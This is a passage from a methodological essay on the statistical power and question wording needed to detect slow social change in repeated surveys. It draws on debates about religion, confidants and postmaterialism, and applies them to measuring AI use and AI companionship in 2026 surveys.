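| 21 annual rounds | 20 | 0.11 | 2.3 |

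The length of the study matters more than the number of survey rounds. Over ten years, surveying every other year instead of every year raises the smallest detectable trend only from 0.30 to 0.37 points, while stopping after four years raises it to one point.

A series can therefore look flat while something is changing. *Religion Holds Steady in America* (Smith, 2025) lists the Pew Research Center's yearly samples from 2020 to 2025, which ranged from about 3,900 to 5,700 people, with margins of error around two points. Six such surveys can reliably detect a trend of about 0.67 points a year or more. If monthly churchgoing were still falling at its 1988–2014 pace of about 0.35 points a year, the six surveys would have about a three in ten chance of showing a statistically significant decline. American religion may have held steady in those years, but the surveys would probably have given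 the same impression if churchgoing had kept falling at that pace.

These thresholds are also optimistic. Gerrodette calls his results minimum estimates because real quantities don't move in a straight line and neighbouring years tend to resemble each other. The formula counts only sampling error. For example, if a recession makes people less trusting for two years, the points will scatter more widely around the line, and researchers will need a steeper trend or a longer series to detect a change.

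### How fast cohort replacement moves a total

Newcomers make up about one adult in sixty each year. If they differ by 20 points from the people they replace, the overall figure moves by 20 / 60, or a third of a point, a year. Cohort replacement lowered American churchgoing at about that pace.

A third of a point a year is just above what eleven annual rounds can detect. With only two rounds, researchers would need to space them more than 13 years apart. If the gap between entrants and leavers is 10 points, the total moves by a sixth of a point a year, and detecting that change takes 17 annual rounds or two rounds almost 27 years apart. Generational change caused by chatbots, even if it has begun, could therefore go undetected into the 2040s, and a flat line in 2030 would be weak evidence against it.

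Comparing the cohorts directly is faster because one survey can detect a 20-point gap, but it again makes the effects of age hard to separate from those of generation.

### Was intense religion declining?

Two pairs of sociologists used the same survey but disagreed about a trend close to this limit. In *The Persistent and Exceptional Intensity of American Religion*, Schnabel and Bock (2017) accepted that Americans were becoming less religious on average but argued that only moderate religion was declining. They found that intense religion persisted from 1989 to 2016, using five indicators: strong affiliation, attending services more than once a week, praying several times a day, taking the Bible literally and belonging to an evangelical group.

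Voas and Chaves (2018), in *Even Intense Religiosity Is Declining in the United States*, replied that this analysis was "not sufficiently sensitive to detect very slow change". They went back to 1973 where they could and found declines in affiliation, attendance and biblical literalism. Religion News Service's *Is American religion exceptional?* (2018) gives some of their figures. The share attending more than once a week fell from 8% in the 1970s to 6.6% in 2012–2016, and the share of biblical literalists fell from 35% in 1984–1990 to 31% in 2010–2016. The 1.4-point drop in frequent attendance is about a sixth of the original share. It would probably not have been detectable from two single rounds of 3,000 people, which can reliably show only changes of about 2.4 points or more, even for an answer this rare. Voas and Chaves pooled several rounds at each end of the period.

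Schnabel and Bock replied in *The Continuing Persistence of Intense Religion in the United States* (2018) that Voas and Chaves had fitted a straight line to a trend that was not straight. Intense religion had peaked during the revival of the 1980s and was back at its earlier level by 1989. A straight line fitted to data that start near such a peak will slope downward even if nothing changes after the peak has passed. The trend in literalism was especially prone to this problem, because NORC first asked about it in 1984, at the height of the revival.

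Schnabel and Bock therefore refitted the trends with a separate term for 1980–1988. In the new fit, prayer and evangelical affiliation rose significantly. The odds of strong affiliation and of very frequent attendance fell by about 0.2% a year, not a statistically significant decline. Literalism still fell among people born in the United States, but the decline disappeared when they included immigrants, a growing share of whom take the Bible literally.

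Schnabel and Bock described the two statistically insignificant declines as persistence. But a 0.2% annual fall in the odds would lower a group's share of the population from 40% to only about 38% over 44 years. If strong affiliation really was declining at the rate they estimated, a survey with 51,805 respondents would have produced a significant result less than half the time. Voas and Chaves made essentially this point in the online comments on their article, where they wrote that the declines were too slow for the slopes to show reliably. Voas and Chaves added that their own starting periods were 1974–1980 for affiliation and 1973–1978 for attendance, mostly before the revival, and that dropping 1980 made no difference.

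On affiliation and attendance, Voas and Chaves have the better case, because a test with so little power can't establish that nothing changed. Their general claim that the intensely religious part of the population is shrinking is harder to defend, since two of the five indicators rose. Combining the indicators doesn't settle the question. Schnabel and Bock tried three combinations, and two rose over time while one stayed level. Voas and Chaves used a different combination, counting people who attended weekly and were certain that God exists, but Schnabel and Bock objected that many moderately religious people would meet both conditions.

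The two sides also disagreed about cohorts. Voas and Chaves again attributed the decline to generational replacement. Schnabel and Bock thought it unjustified to assume that few people become much more religious with age. They also pointed out that intensely religious Americans have 0.2 to 0.6 more children on average, which could offset some of the losses.

The choice of first year could change the measured trend even for a single indicator. According to Science News' *U.S. religion is increasingly polarized*, evangelicals grew from 18% of the population in 1972 to about 28% in 1989, then stayed there until 2016. A comparison that starts in 1989 would therefore miss the rise. According to the Pew Research Center, 29% of respondents to the General Social Survey attended services nearly every week in 2014, down from at least a third in the 1970s and 1980s and 31% in 2006. But the figure was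 already as low in 1996 and 2000, so a comparison that starts in either of those years shows no decline.

Research on AI will have the same difficulty with the pandemic. If 50% of adults saw friends every week in 2019, 40% in 2021 and 46% in 2025, a study of the spread of chatbots would find a four-point fall in weekly contact if it started from 2019, but a six-point rise if it started from 2021. A researcher might also have good reasons to leave out 2020 and 2021 as exceptional, as Schnabel and Bock did with the Reagan years. The choice is much more convincing if the researcher announces the first year, the treatment of the pandemic and the shape of the trend before seeing the results.

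### Does AI spread too fast for these methods?

Religion declined over most of a century, while ChatGPT came into general use within a few years. Methods that compare generations may therefore be useless for studying such a technology, since it will have changed several times before the next cohort grows up.

Use of AI can jump within a year, but a jump is easy to measure. With a design effect of 1.5, two surveys of 1,000 people each can reliably detect a difference of about eight percentage points. Researchers can therefore track use with small surveys several times a year.

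The consequences of use are likely to change more slowly than use itself. A man may start asking a chatbot for advice in one week, but his views on what friends owe each other took years to form, and his friends have their own views. An effect on users is also smaller in the national average. If a third of adults rely on AI for personal matters and this makes them six percentage points less likely to confide in a friend, the population figure falls by two points, less than half the change that two survey rounds of 3,000 people can detect. Even a rapid and fairly large effect on users could look like a slow drift or not show up at all.

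Different outcomes therefore need different schedules. Annual rounds make sense for a habit such as whom people consult first, which could change as quickly as the technology. For trust or values, researchers can wait longer between rounds if they accept a later answer. Detecting a trend of a third of a point a year takes ten years with 11 annual rounds, 12 years with seven rounds two years apart, or 15 years with four rounds five years apart. The last schedule requires 12,000 interviews instead of the 33,000 needed for annual rounds, but it delays the result by five years.

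Gerrodette found a similar trade-off for a sea otter population growing by 5% a year. Annual counts would detect the growth in seven years, using eight surveys. Counts every third year would need only four surveys but take nine years, by which time the population would have grown by 55% instead of 41%. If the concern is that people may come to depend on something before anyone notices, the extra growth matters more than the money saved by running fewer surveys.

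The methods built on generations are still necessary for finding out whether a change will last. They just can't provide an early warning.

### Baselines from before ChatGPT

None of these schedules helps if the series starts too late. Researchers can no longer go back to 2019 and ask a random sample of adults how often they confide in friends. They could ask people in 2026 to remember, but people remember ordinary habits poorly and tend to reconstruct the past from how they live now. Some of the adults of 2019 have also died. Adults who have never used a chatbot can't substitute for a 2019 sample, because they differ from users in age, education and probably sociability, and many of their friends use chatbots.

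A single figure from before late 2022 isn't enough either. If confiding was already falling by half a point a year, a further fall of two points by 2026 is what anyone would have expected without AI. Researchers need several earlier rounds to know the previous trend. A few long-running surveys have them:

| Outcome | Where earlier rounds exist |
|---|---|
| Trust in other people | General Social Survey since 1972; European Social Survey since 2002; British Social Attitudes in some years |
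| Time with others | General Social Survey questions on evenings with friends and relatives since 1974; European Social Survey since 2002; American Time Use Survey since 2003 |
| Having someone to confide in | European Social Survey since 2002, with a change of wording in 2012; General Social Survey in 1985 and 2004 |
| Whom people would turn to first when feeling low | British Social Attitudes in 1986 and 2001; General Social Survey in 2002 |
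| Loneliness | European Social Survey in several rounds, including 2006, 2012 and 2014 |

Trust and time with others have the best baselines. The American Time Use Survey is especially useful because respondents account for a whole day and report who was with them, so its results depend less on people's general impression of how sociable they are. Loneliness and whom people confide in first are closest to the worries about AI, but there are long gaps between the surveys that measure them.

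The gaps between survey rounds limit what a new round can show. According to Cal State Fullerton's *Sociology professor to add questions to 2026 General Social Survey*, researchers will be able to compare answers from 2026 with answers from 2002 on questions that the sociologist Ed Collom relates to studies of weak ties and social isolation. But any difference could have arisen at any time in those 24 years, which also brought smartphones, social media and the pandemic.

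The European data are more regular. The European Social Survey requires most countries to aim for a sample worth at least 1,500 people after allowing for the design effect. With samples of that size, researchers can reliably detect a change of about five points between two rounds, or a steady trend of about 0.23 points a year across the nine rounds from 2002 to 2018. The next round was the last before ChatGPT, but nine countries replaced interviewers with self-completed questionnaires because of the pandemic. The survey's *ESS10 note on data modes* advises caution in comparing those results with earlier rounds, since people may answer sensitive questions differently without an interviewer present.

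All the countries are now due to switch to self-completion from 2027–28. To measure the effect, most of them used both interviews and self-completion in the 2025–26 round. In Britain, UKRI's *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026) gives a target of 1,113 people for each method. At best, samples of that size can reliably detect a difference of about six points between the methods, so a smaller one could be mistaken for social change in the British series. Somewhat reassuringly, *Switching a Face-to-Face Survey to Self-Completion in Germany* (Schanze, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found only small differences between the self-completion round and the interview rounds before and after it.

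The General Social Survey made a similar change between 2018 and 2021, when NORC moved from mainly face-to-face interviews to mail and web. Over the same period, the share of respondents with no religion rose by five points. That is above the 4.4-point threshold, but some of the rise may have come from religious people being less willing to answer online, which a power calculation does not account for.

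The American series may also be interrupted. The National Science Foundation, which pays for it, had planned a four-year award of $14 million to $16 million for the 2026 and 2028 rounds. The grant it made, *The General Social Survey, Data Platform, Methodological Innovation, and Dissemination Enhancement*, is for about $8 million and ends in August 2027. In April 2026 the US administration also announced that it intended to dismantle the foundation's social science directorate, as reported by COSSA (2026), an association that lobbies for social science. Without a 2028 round, there would be no newer answers to compare with those from 2026 until at least 2030.

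## Keeping questions comparable while AI changes

The calculations for detecting a trend depend on a question measuring the same thing in every round. If it doesn't, a survey can show a large and statistically significant change in a population that has barely changed. Social scientists have had long disputes about two apparent trends of this kind: a fall in the number of people Americans confide in, and a shift towards what Ronald Inglehart called postmaterialist values. In both cases, the wording of the question had stayed the same.

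### The missing confidants

In 1985 and 2004, interviewers for the General Social Survey asked roughly 1,500 people each time to look back over six months and answer the question "who are the people with whom you discussed matters important to you?" They wrote down first names or initials, asked for more if someone gave fewer than five, and then asked further questions about each person named. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2006) reported in *Social Isolation in America* that the average number of names had fallen from 2.94 to 2.08, and the share of people who named nobody had risen from 10.0% to 24.6%. With a design effect of 1.5, the rise in that share is nearly nine standard errors, too large for chance to explain.

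Newspapers widely reported the finding. According to Pew Research Center's *Social Isolation and New Technology* (2009), the three sociologists suggested that the internet and mobile phones might have contributed. They also warned that their data might overstate the number of isolated people.

Three years later, Fischer argued in *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* that the result was almost certainly an artefact of how the survey measured confidants. Other questions in the General Social Survey showed no similar result. The share of people who never spent an evening with friends was 10% in 1985–87 and 9% in 2002–06. In 2002, only 5% had no friend or relative close enough to discuss a personal problem with, even though that question left out colleagues and family at home. Of the people who named no confidant in 2004, 80% said elsewhere in the interview that they kept in contact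 with at least three friends or relatives.

Fischer also looked at who had named nobody. These are some of his percentages:

| Group | 1985 | 1987 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 8.9 | 5.4 | 25.0 |
| Married | 6.6 | 3.6 | 22.2 |
| Postgraduate degree | 1.1 | 1.2 | 16.2 |
| "Friendly, interested", according to the interviewer | 6.0 | 3.7 | 23.7 |
| Member of four or more types of organisation | not asked | 2.8 | 14.9 |

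The figure for married people is especially odd, since most of them lived with an obvious confidant. Among married people who named anyone, roughly a quarter left out their spouse in each of the three years, which suggests that interviewers in 2004 had not discouraged people from naming a spouse. The change was in how many gave no name at all.

One possible cause was the question's position in 2004, near the end of the interview and straight after a long set of questions about clubs and associations. Interviewers had just asked members for the address, telephone number and website of one of their organisations, and for the name and number of one of its leaders. Some people may then have said "nobody" to avoid giving more details. Fischer admits this can't be the whole explanation. People who belonged to no organisation had skipped those follow-up questions, yet 34% of them named nobody in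 2004, compared with 8% in 1987.

He therefore also suspected a technical error that had recorded people more or less at random as naming nobody. To test this, he took the 1985 answers and moved 20% of the people in every category to zero. This produced 27% without a confidant, close to the 25% in the 2004 data. The rest of the simulation fits less well, leaving 15% of people with five names when only 7% gave five in 2004.

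In their reply, *Models and Marginals*, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2009) agreed that the 2004 data contained too many zeros, meaning people recorded as naming no confidants. NORC had by then found 41 people whom it had wrongly recorded this way. McPherson and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that 208 of the remaining 356 zeros in 2004 were spurious, compared with 42 of 136 in 1985. Without the spurious cases, the share of people with no confidants rose only from 6% to 10%. But in the model, the average number of confidants still fell by about one. They argued that random recoding to zero could not explain this drop, because people who did name someone also named fewer confidants. Their original figures imply that the average in this group fell from about 3.3 to 2.8.

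That argument works against a purely random error but is weaker against fatigue, because a tired respondent may stop at two names as easily as at none. The model accounts for fatigue only as far as it showed up in skipped questions and interviewers' ratings of how cooperative respondents were.

Interviewers also had a reason to keep the list short, since every name gave them more questions to read out. Peter Marsden had already studied their influence on this kind of question in a report for the survey, *Interviewer Effects in Measuring Network Size Using a Single Name Generator* (Marsden, 2001). In 2013 the sociologists Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin applied the idea to the dispute, in an article whose abstract Lewis (2013) reprinted in *Buddy system*. They found that some interviewers in 2004 had recorded highly improbable levels of isolation. In the 2010 round, interviewers affected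 the results more in two versions of the questionnaire that were more likely to tire them or teach them to avoid follow-ups. Paik and Sanchagrin concluded that the shrinking networks were an artefact.

Lee and Bearman (2017) proposed another explanation. The 2004 interviews took place during a bitter presidential election, and the number of names people gave fell sharply around the first televised debate. They think people began to hear "important matters" as political matters. For example, a woman who had talked to her sister for months about a divorce, but to nobody about the war in Iraq, might have named no one. *Political isolation in America* (Lee and Bearman, 2020) reported that networks were smaller still in a survey of 1,055 Americans during the 2016 election, when people again often took the phrase to mean politics.

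Nobody has established how much each of these causes contributed. Fischer's best guess was that Americans' networks had changed little. That seems right about isolation, but the number of confidants may have fallen modestly. Even with the wording fixed, earlier questions in the survey, the interviewers and the news could still affect the answers.

### Prices, jobs and postmaterialism

Inglehart theorized that people form their basic values in youth and largely keep them. He expected generations that grew up with depression and war to put material security first, and those raised in the long prosperity after 1945 to care more about self-expression and having a say. As younger generations replaced older ones, rich countries would slowly become more "postmaterialist".

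To measure this, interviewers for the Eurobarometer, a regular survey of European countries, asked people to choose the most important and second most important of four national goals:

- maintaining order in the nation
- giving people more say in important government decisions
- fighting rising prices
- protecting freedom of speech

Researchers classified people who chose maintaining order and fighting rising prices as materialists, people who chose having more say in government and protecting free speech as postmaterialists, and everyone else as mixed. From the 1970s on, the balance moved towards postmaterialism.

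Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change*, describe the problem critics saw. In the early 1980s, inflation fell in much of Western Europe and unemployment rose. Suppose a man had chosen prices and order in 1979. By 1985 he was more worried about losing his job, but jobs were not on the list, so he chose order and free speech. The survey now counted him as mixed, although he was as concerned about material security as before. The critics had earlier found that postmaterialism rose with unemployment, the opposite of what Inglehart's theory would predict.

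Clarke and colleagues tested this with a split-ballot survey in Canada in February 1996, when inflation was 1.6% and unemployment 9.7%. A random half of their sample got the usual list, and the other half got a list with "creating more jobs" in place of "fighting rising prices". Of the people with the usual list, 15% put prices first, while 52% of those with the new list put jobs first. With the usual list, 25% counted as materialists and 17% as postmaterialists, a balance of −8. With the jobs item, the figures were 38% and 11%, a balance of −27. Replacing one of the four items moved the main indicator by 19 points.

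Inglehart had accepted that high inflation affected the answers. In reply to the earlier work, he and two co-authors argued that the strange link with unemployment disappeared once a regression included a steady upward trend, which they took to represent generational replacement. The critics objected that the trend might just as well reflect unemployment rising while inflation fell. With so few years of data, no regression could reliably separate the two explanations.

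The Canadian experiment is the best evidence in the dispute, and it shows that answers to the battery depended heavily on the state of the economy at the time. It does not show how much of the European shift was spurious, because nobody had given half of a 1976 sample the jobs version. It also does not refute the theory about youth. People of all ages saw the same four goals in any given year, so the choice of goals cannot explain a gap between cohorts unless the young and the old differed in how much they worried about jobs.

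### What counts as AI

Unlike "important matters" and "rising prices", the term "AI" is changing in meaning as companies build chatbots into search engines, phones and office software. A woman who typed a medical question into a search engine in 2021 got a list of links. If she does the same in 2026, she may get a paragraph written by a language model above the links. If a survey asks whether she uses AI for health advice, she could truthfully change her answer from no to yes even though her habits haven't changed. Surveys are also likely to miss some AI use, because people may stop calling a feature AI once they are used to it.

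Researchers have handled this in different ways. The research group Epoch AI mainly lists products. In its *Polling the Public on AI Usage*, people tick which of about a dozen services they used in the past seven days and then estimate how many messages they sent. The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey instead describes what the technology does. Interviewers asked roughly 36,600 workers whether they used AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and named a few examples (Henseke, *From Exposure to Adoption*, 2026). Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) uses a written definition of "AI chatbot" with a list of exceptions.

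| Questionnaire | What counts | Period | What people report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Named services, plus a box for others | Past 7 days | Services used, number of messages |
| European Working Conditions Survey | AI at work that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations | None given | Yes or no |
| Digital Wellness Lab | Chatbots, but not search summaries or simple voice assistants | Past 3 months | Seven levels, from never to a few times a day or more |

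An office worker might read AI summaries in her search results every day, let her email program suggest replies, and have last opened ChatGPT five weeks ago. She probably doesn't count as a user under Epoch AI's question, but she does under the definition written for teenagers, only because of ChatGPT. Her answer to the European question depends on whether she considers replying to an email a complex mental task.

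The approaches also become outdated in different ways. A list of products is concrete, but researchers must keep updating it, and each update slightly changes the question's wording. The European examples include Jasper, a writing tool that many respondents in a later round may not recognise. Digital Wellness Lab gives Siri and Alexa as examples of voice assistants that handle only simple requests. A teenager whose Alexa can hold a conversation has to decide whether to follow the example or the definition.

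European surveys show how widely the answers can vary. Henseke reports that 12% of workers said yes to the working conditions item in 2024. He calculates from a 2025 Eurostat survey that about 15% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI for work in the previous three months. In a 2024–25 telephone survey, 30% of workers reported using "AI-powered tools" over twelve months. These surveys also differ in date and population, so the 18-point range is not purely an effect of wording. Charting the three figures in order would suggest rapid growth, but nobody could say how much of it was real.

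### The Census Bureau's new question

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". The Bureau then widened it to cover any business function, including marketing and accounting.

According to the think tank Economic Innovation Group, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025 under the old wording, and was 17.3% under the new wording. The share therefore rose more when the wording changed than in the previous twenty months. From December 2025 to May 2026, it stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

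A reader who doesn't know that the question's wording changed will see a sudden boom in business AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains the change in a note under its chart, but people can easily lose such notes when they copy a chart. The old wording had already misled some economists. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that, in several early papers, economists took the low figures as evidence that firms were slow to adopt AI and puzzled over why so many more workers said they used it.

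Economists at the St. Louis Fed also tried to predict the result of a broader question. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. The economists applied that ratio to the American figure of 7% from early 2025 and estimated 34%, twice the share later measured with the new question. They suggest the gap arises partly because European firms see a list of eight specific technologies, while American firms get one general question with a few examples. The ratio from the European survey was a poor substitute for trying both wordings on the same population.

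The period a question covers also affects the results. Statistics Canada (2025) reported that 12.2% of Canadian businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous twelve months. The old American question had similar wording but asked about the previous two weeks. A firm that tried a chatbot once in January counts as a user in a Canadian survey that June, but not in an American one.

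### A fixed core

The simplest way to keep answers comparable is to ask a short set of core questions that never changes. Researchers can put questions about new products in a separate block and revise those as often as they like. The confidants dispute suggests that each core question should also always follow the same questions and lead to the same amount of further work. Core questions should come before any mention of AI, unless they are about AI.

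A fixed core of questions takes up interview time in every round, and researchers must keep paying for questions that may look dated. It can also preserve a mistake, as Inglehart's battery did by measuring the wrong economic worry for years. A broad description, such as "a computer program that answers you in ordinary language", will probably last longer than a list of brands, but it leaves more for respondents to interpret.

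### Linking an old wording to a new one

When researchers have to change a question, they can measure the effect with a split-ballot test. For example, a survey might ask adults whether they used AI for personal advice in the past month. In 2026, the researchers would give the old wording to a random half of the sample and the new wording to the other half.

| Year | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
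| 2024 | 20% | |
| 2025 | 24% | |
| 2026 | 28% | 38% |
| 2027 | | 41% |

1. Compare the halves in 2026. They are random halves of one population in one year, so apart from chance, the ten-point gap comes from the wording.
2. Convert the earlier years. Adding ten points gives 30% for 2024 and 34% for 2025. The linked series then runs 30, 34, 38, 41, a rise of 11 points instead of the 21 points that a careless reader would see.
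3. Try a ratio as well. The new wording produced 38/28, or 1.36, times as many users. Multiplying by that gives 27% for 2024 and 33% for 2025, so the rise is 14 points. Addition makes sense if the new wording brings in a group of constant size, and multiplication if the old wording always caught the same fraction of users.
4. Work out the uncertainty. With 3,000 respondents in the round and a design effect of 1.5, the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about four points either way.
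5. Repeat the split later, when use has moved further. If the old wording eventually gives 50%, addition predicts 60% under the new wording and multiplication predicts 68%. A second test could tell these apart.

The Canadian experiment shows why the fifth step matters. The gap between the prices list and the jobs list would presumably have been smaller in a year of high inflation. Similarly, a broader AI question may pick up few extra people while chatbots are separate products, but many once chatbots are part of office software. A single link would then be wrong for most of the series.

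Linking also makes small changes harder to detect. If the wording had stayed the same, with 3,000 people in every round, researchers could reliably detect a change of about 3.8 points between 2024 and 2027. With linking, the change would have to be about 7.1 points, because the errors of both half-samples are added to those of 2024 and 2027. Another 3,000 interviews in 2026 would lower this only to about 5.7. Still, the lost precision is minor compared with losing the earlier data. The Census Bureau's survey goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, so splitting even one round between two wordings would closely measure the difference between their results.

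### Do different groups mean the same thing?

Two people who each ask a chatbot about their health three times a week may describe their habit differently. A student whose friends use chatbots all day might say "rarely", while her grandfather, who knows nobody else who uses one, might say "often". Comparing their answers would wrongly suggest an age difference in use. Statisticians call a measure invariant if people with the same underlying habit or attitude tend to give the same answers, whatever their group or the year they are surveyed.

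1. Ask several questions about the same thing. For delegated judgment, these might be how often people follow an AI system's advice without checking it, let it choose between options, and ask it who was right in a quarrel.
2. Check that the answers go together in every group.
3. Check that each question is related equally strongly to the common factor behind the answers in every group.
4. Check that people at the same level of that factor answer each question alike. If they do, researchers can compare the groups' averages.

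Measures of postmaterialism often failed at an early stage. *Is Czech Society 'Post-materialist'?* (Rabušic, 2000) found that Inglehart's longer, twelve-item battery did not work in Czechoslovak data from 1990 and 1991. *Postmaterialism in world societies* reports that three four-item indexes were almost unrelated to one another. In three-quarters of the countries studied, the indexes did not meet the minimum criteria for measuring a single dimension, so it makes little sense to rank those countries by postmaterialism.

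Testing for invariance requires several questions rather than one, and enough respondents in every group. If the test fails, researchers may have no valid comparison to publish. The test can also miss a change that affects all the questions equally. For example, if every question contains the word "AI" and people come to understand the word more broadly, the answers may rise together and still pass every check.

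A follow-up question costs less and can catch some of these problems. For the survey in *Transformation of social relationships in COVID-19 America*, researchers asked people who named no confidant whether they had nobody to talk to or nothing important to discuss. In an AI survey, interviewers could ask everyone who reports using AI what they used last and what for. Someone would then have to read and code the answers.

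### Asking about the function

Researchers can avoid much of the trouble with the word "AI" by asking about a task instead of the technology. "Whom or what did you last consult about a hard decision?" makes sense to someone who has never heard of ChatGPT, and would have made sense in 1985. The answers also show what AI is replacing. If the share who name an AI system rises by five points, researchers can see whether fewer people named friends, doctors, websites or "nobody".

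In a question of this type, Digital Wellness Lab asks teenagers how likely they would be to seek help with a personal or emotional problem from a friend, a parent, a health professional, an adult at school, an online group or an AI chatbot. Before this question, they read a definition of AI chatbots and answer two questions about using them. That may make a chatbot come to mind more readily than it would when they needed help. Moving the question to the start would do no harm in the first round, but in later rounds the move would need a split-ballot test.

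Questions about function also have weaknesses. The meaning of "a hard decision" could drift, as that of "important matters" did. Asking only about the last occasion gives one event per person, so rare answers need large samples. If 3% of adults name an AI system, the figure would have to reach about 4.7% before researchers could reliably detect the rise with two rounds of 3,000 people each. Some answers are also hard to classify, as when a man asks his brother, who reads him a chatbot's reply.

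Older surveys that asked whom people would turn to first when feeling low listed only people as possible answers. Researchers who repeat that list unchanged will repeat the problem of the missing jobs item, because someone whose first choice is a chatbot will have to name a friend or nobody. If they add AI to the list, the new answers will no longer be directly comparable with the earlier ones. The safest course is to give each list to a random half of the sample, although this leaves only half as many people to compare with the earlier rounds.

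## What current surveys of AI companionship and advice show

About one American adult in ten uses a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and about one in 25 uses one for companionship. These figures come from Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, mostly online. Pew asked whether people "ever use" an AI chatbot, and 49% said yes. It asked those users whether they ever did so "for emotional support or advice" (20% said yes) or "for companionship" (8%). Pew recruits its panel by mail from a random sample of the population, so people can't sign themselves up online.

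Other surveys from 2026 found rates of AI companionship as high as one person in three, but they mostly sampled younger people or defined companionship more broadly.

### What counts as a companion

In May 2026 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 4,268 American internet users for Elon University. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports that 27% of adult internet users were "AI companion users", meaning they had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes: entertaining themselves, sharing their thoughts and experiences, getting personal advice, finding companionship when lonely, discussing their feelings, roleplaying situations they might face, or having romantic chats. Someone who had used a language model only once in that period, for entertainment, would count.

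Elon University's press release (2026) described the same 27% as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI. Some of them would object to that description. One wrote in the survey, "The idea of it being anything personal is abhorrent to me."

The survey's other answers make it possible to try narrower definitions. For example, Rainie and Husser (2026), who ran the survey, report that 38% of the companion users had asked for personal advice, which is about 10% of all the internet users. The same multiplication gives the rest of this table:

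| Definition | Share of US adult internet users |
|---|---|
| Any of the seven purposes | 27% |
| Used AI for entertainment | 18% |
| Asked AI for personal advice | 10% |
| Considers AI a friend | 8% |
| Used AI when lonely | 5% |
| Would rather talk with AI than with friends or family | 3% |
| Used AI for romantic chat | 2% |

(YouGov asked only the companion users about friendship and whom they would rather talk with, so those two rows assume that nobody else would have chosen AI.)

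If the Elon survey had left entertainment off its list, the headline figure would have been between 10% and 27%, depending on how many people reported entertainment as their only qualifying purpose. Its figures for advice and loneliness are close to Pew's 10% and 4%, even though the two surveys recruited people quite differently.

The largest survey of young people comes from Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Gallup's launch page, *Boston Children's Hospital*, also names the social media company Pinterest in its title. The survey ran online in 16 countries among people aged 15 to 22. A Russian newspaper article, Век's *Исследование* (2026), gives the sample size as 15,925. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.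 About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

Even if all of the 7% without a strong in-person friendship used AI as a companion, at least 26% of the age group would have both an AI companion and a strong in-person friendship, out of the 33% who use AI this way. So most AI companion users in this age group have friends. That doesn't show whether they see those friends less often than they otherwise would. The researchers say their data can't establish whether AI companionship supplements human relationships or replaces them.

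Gault also describes the 33% as young people who "had an AI companion". That phrase suggests a lasting attachment to one character, but someone could have used AI as a companion only once. According to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), a study in 11 countries by the Christian youth organisation Young Life found that more than a third of adolescents and young adults said they had an AI companion. Most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Elon's figure for adults under 30 is 36%, but it includes people who used AI only for amusement, so it doesn't directly confirm the other two.

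Surveys about advice vary in the same way. In Britain, Opinium polled 2,000 adults for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports that 21% of adults and 42% of Generation Z adults used AI chatbots for personal guidance. The gap between this 21% and Pew's 10% is weak evidence of a difference between the two countries, because "personal guidance" probably covers more than Pew's "emotional support or advice", and the British figures came out eight months after Pew's survey.

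Of the British users, 54% (about 11% of all adults) found AI more helpful than family and friends, and another 30% found it equally helpful. One would expect the first figure to be high, since people who found a chatbot useless have mostly stopped asking it.

### Which figures show a change

Each of these companionship and advice figures was measured only once. Some figures for general AI use look more like trends. They come from Pew, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and from a second Elon survey described in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026).

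| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: interacts with AI several times a day or more | 28% (December 2022) | 36% (February 2026) | Yes |
| Pew Research Center: uses chatbots | 33% (August 2024) | 49% (February 2026) | No: "have you ever used", then "do you ever use" |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: used AI almost every day in the past month | 22% (February–March 2026) | 16% (June–July 2026) | Yes |
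| Rainie and Anderson: uses a language model | 52% (January 2025) | 65% (May 2026) | No: "ever use", then "in the past week" |

Rainie and Anderson present the last row as growth in weekly use. But in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), the 52% are people who said they had ever used a language model. In that survey, 27% used one several times a week or more and 25% used one less often. Some of the less frequent users must have used one in the week before the survey, so weekly use in January 2025 was between 27% and 52%. If the 65% is right, weekly use rose by at least 13 points and probably by much more.

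The 65% may be too high, though. In March 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 adults from a probability panel Epoch AI's question about which AI services they had used in the past week. About half had used at least one, and 49% had used none. Use is unlikely to have grown by 15 points in ten weeks, so most of the difference probably comes from the questions or the samples.

The Elon surveys also asked users about delegated judgment. In 2025, 33% said they had felt they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and in 2026 the figure was 39%. Only 261 people got this question in 2025, so that year's figure has a margin of error of seven points either way, and the six-point rise could easily be chance. The rise could also come from the many people who started using AI between the two surveys, with no change among earlier users.

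Pew's question about interacting with AI is the longest of these series, with five rounds. The share fell from 28% in December 2022 to 22% in February 2024, even as chatbots were spreading, then rose to 27%, 31% and 36%. A change in the survey may explain the dip. In the other rounds before 2026, Pew also asked how much people had heard about AI, and that question defined AI as technology that learns to do things such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew lists no such question for February 2024, so fewer people may have thought of the voice assistant on their phone. Pew had also dropped the definition by 2026, but the figure still rose, so the recent growth is probably real.

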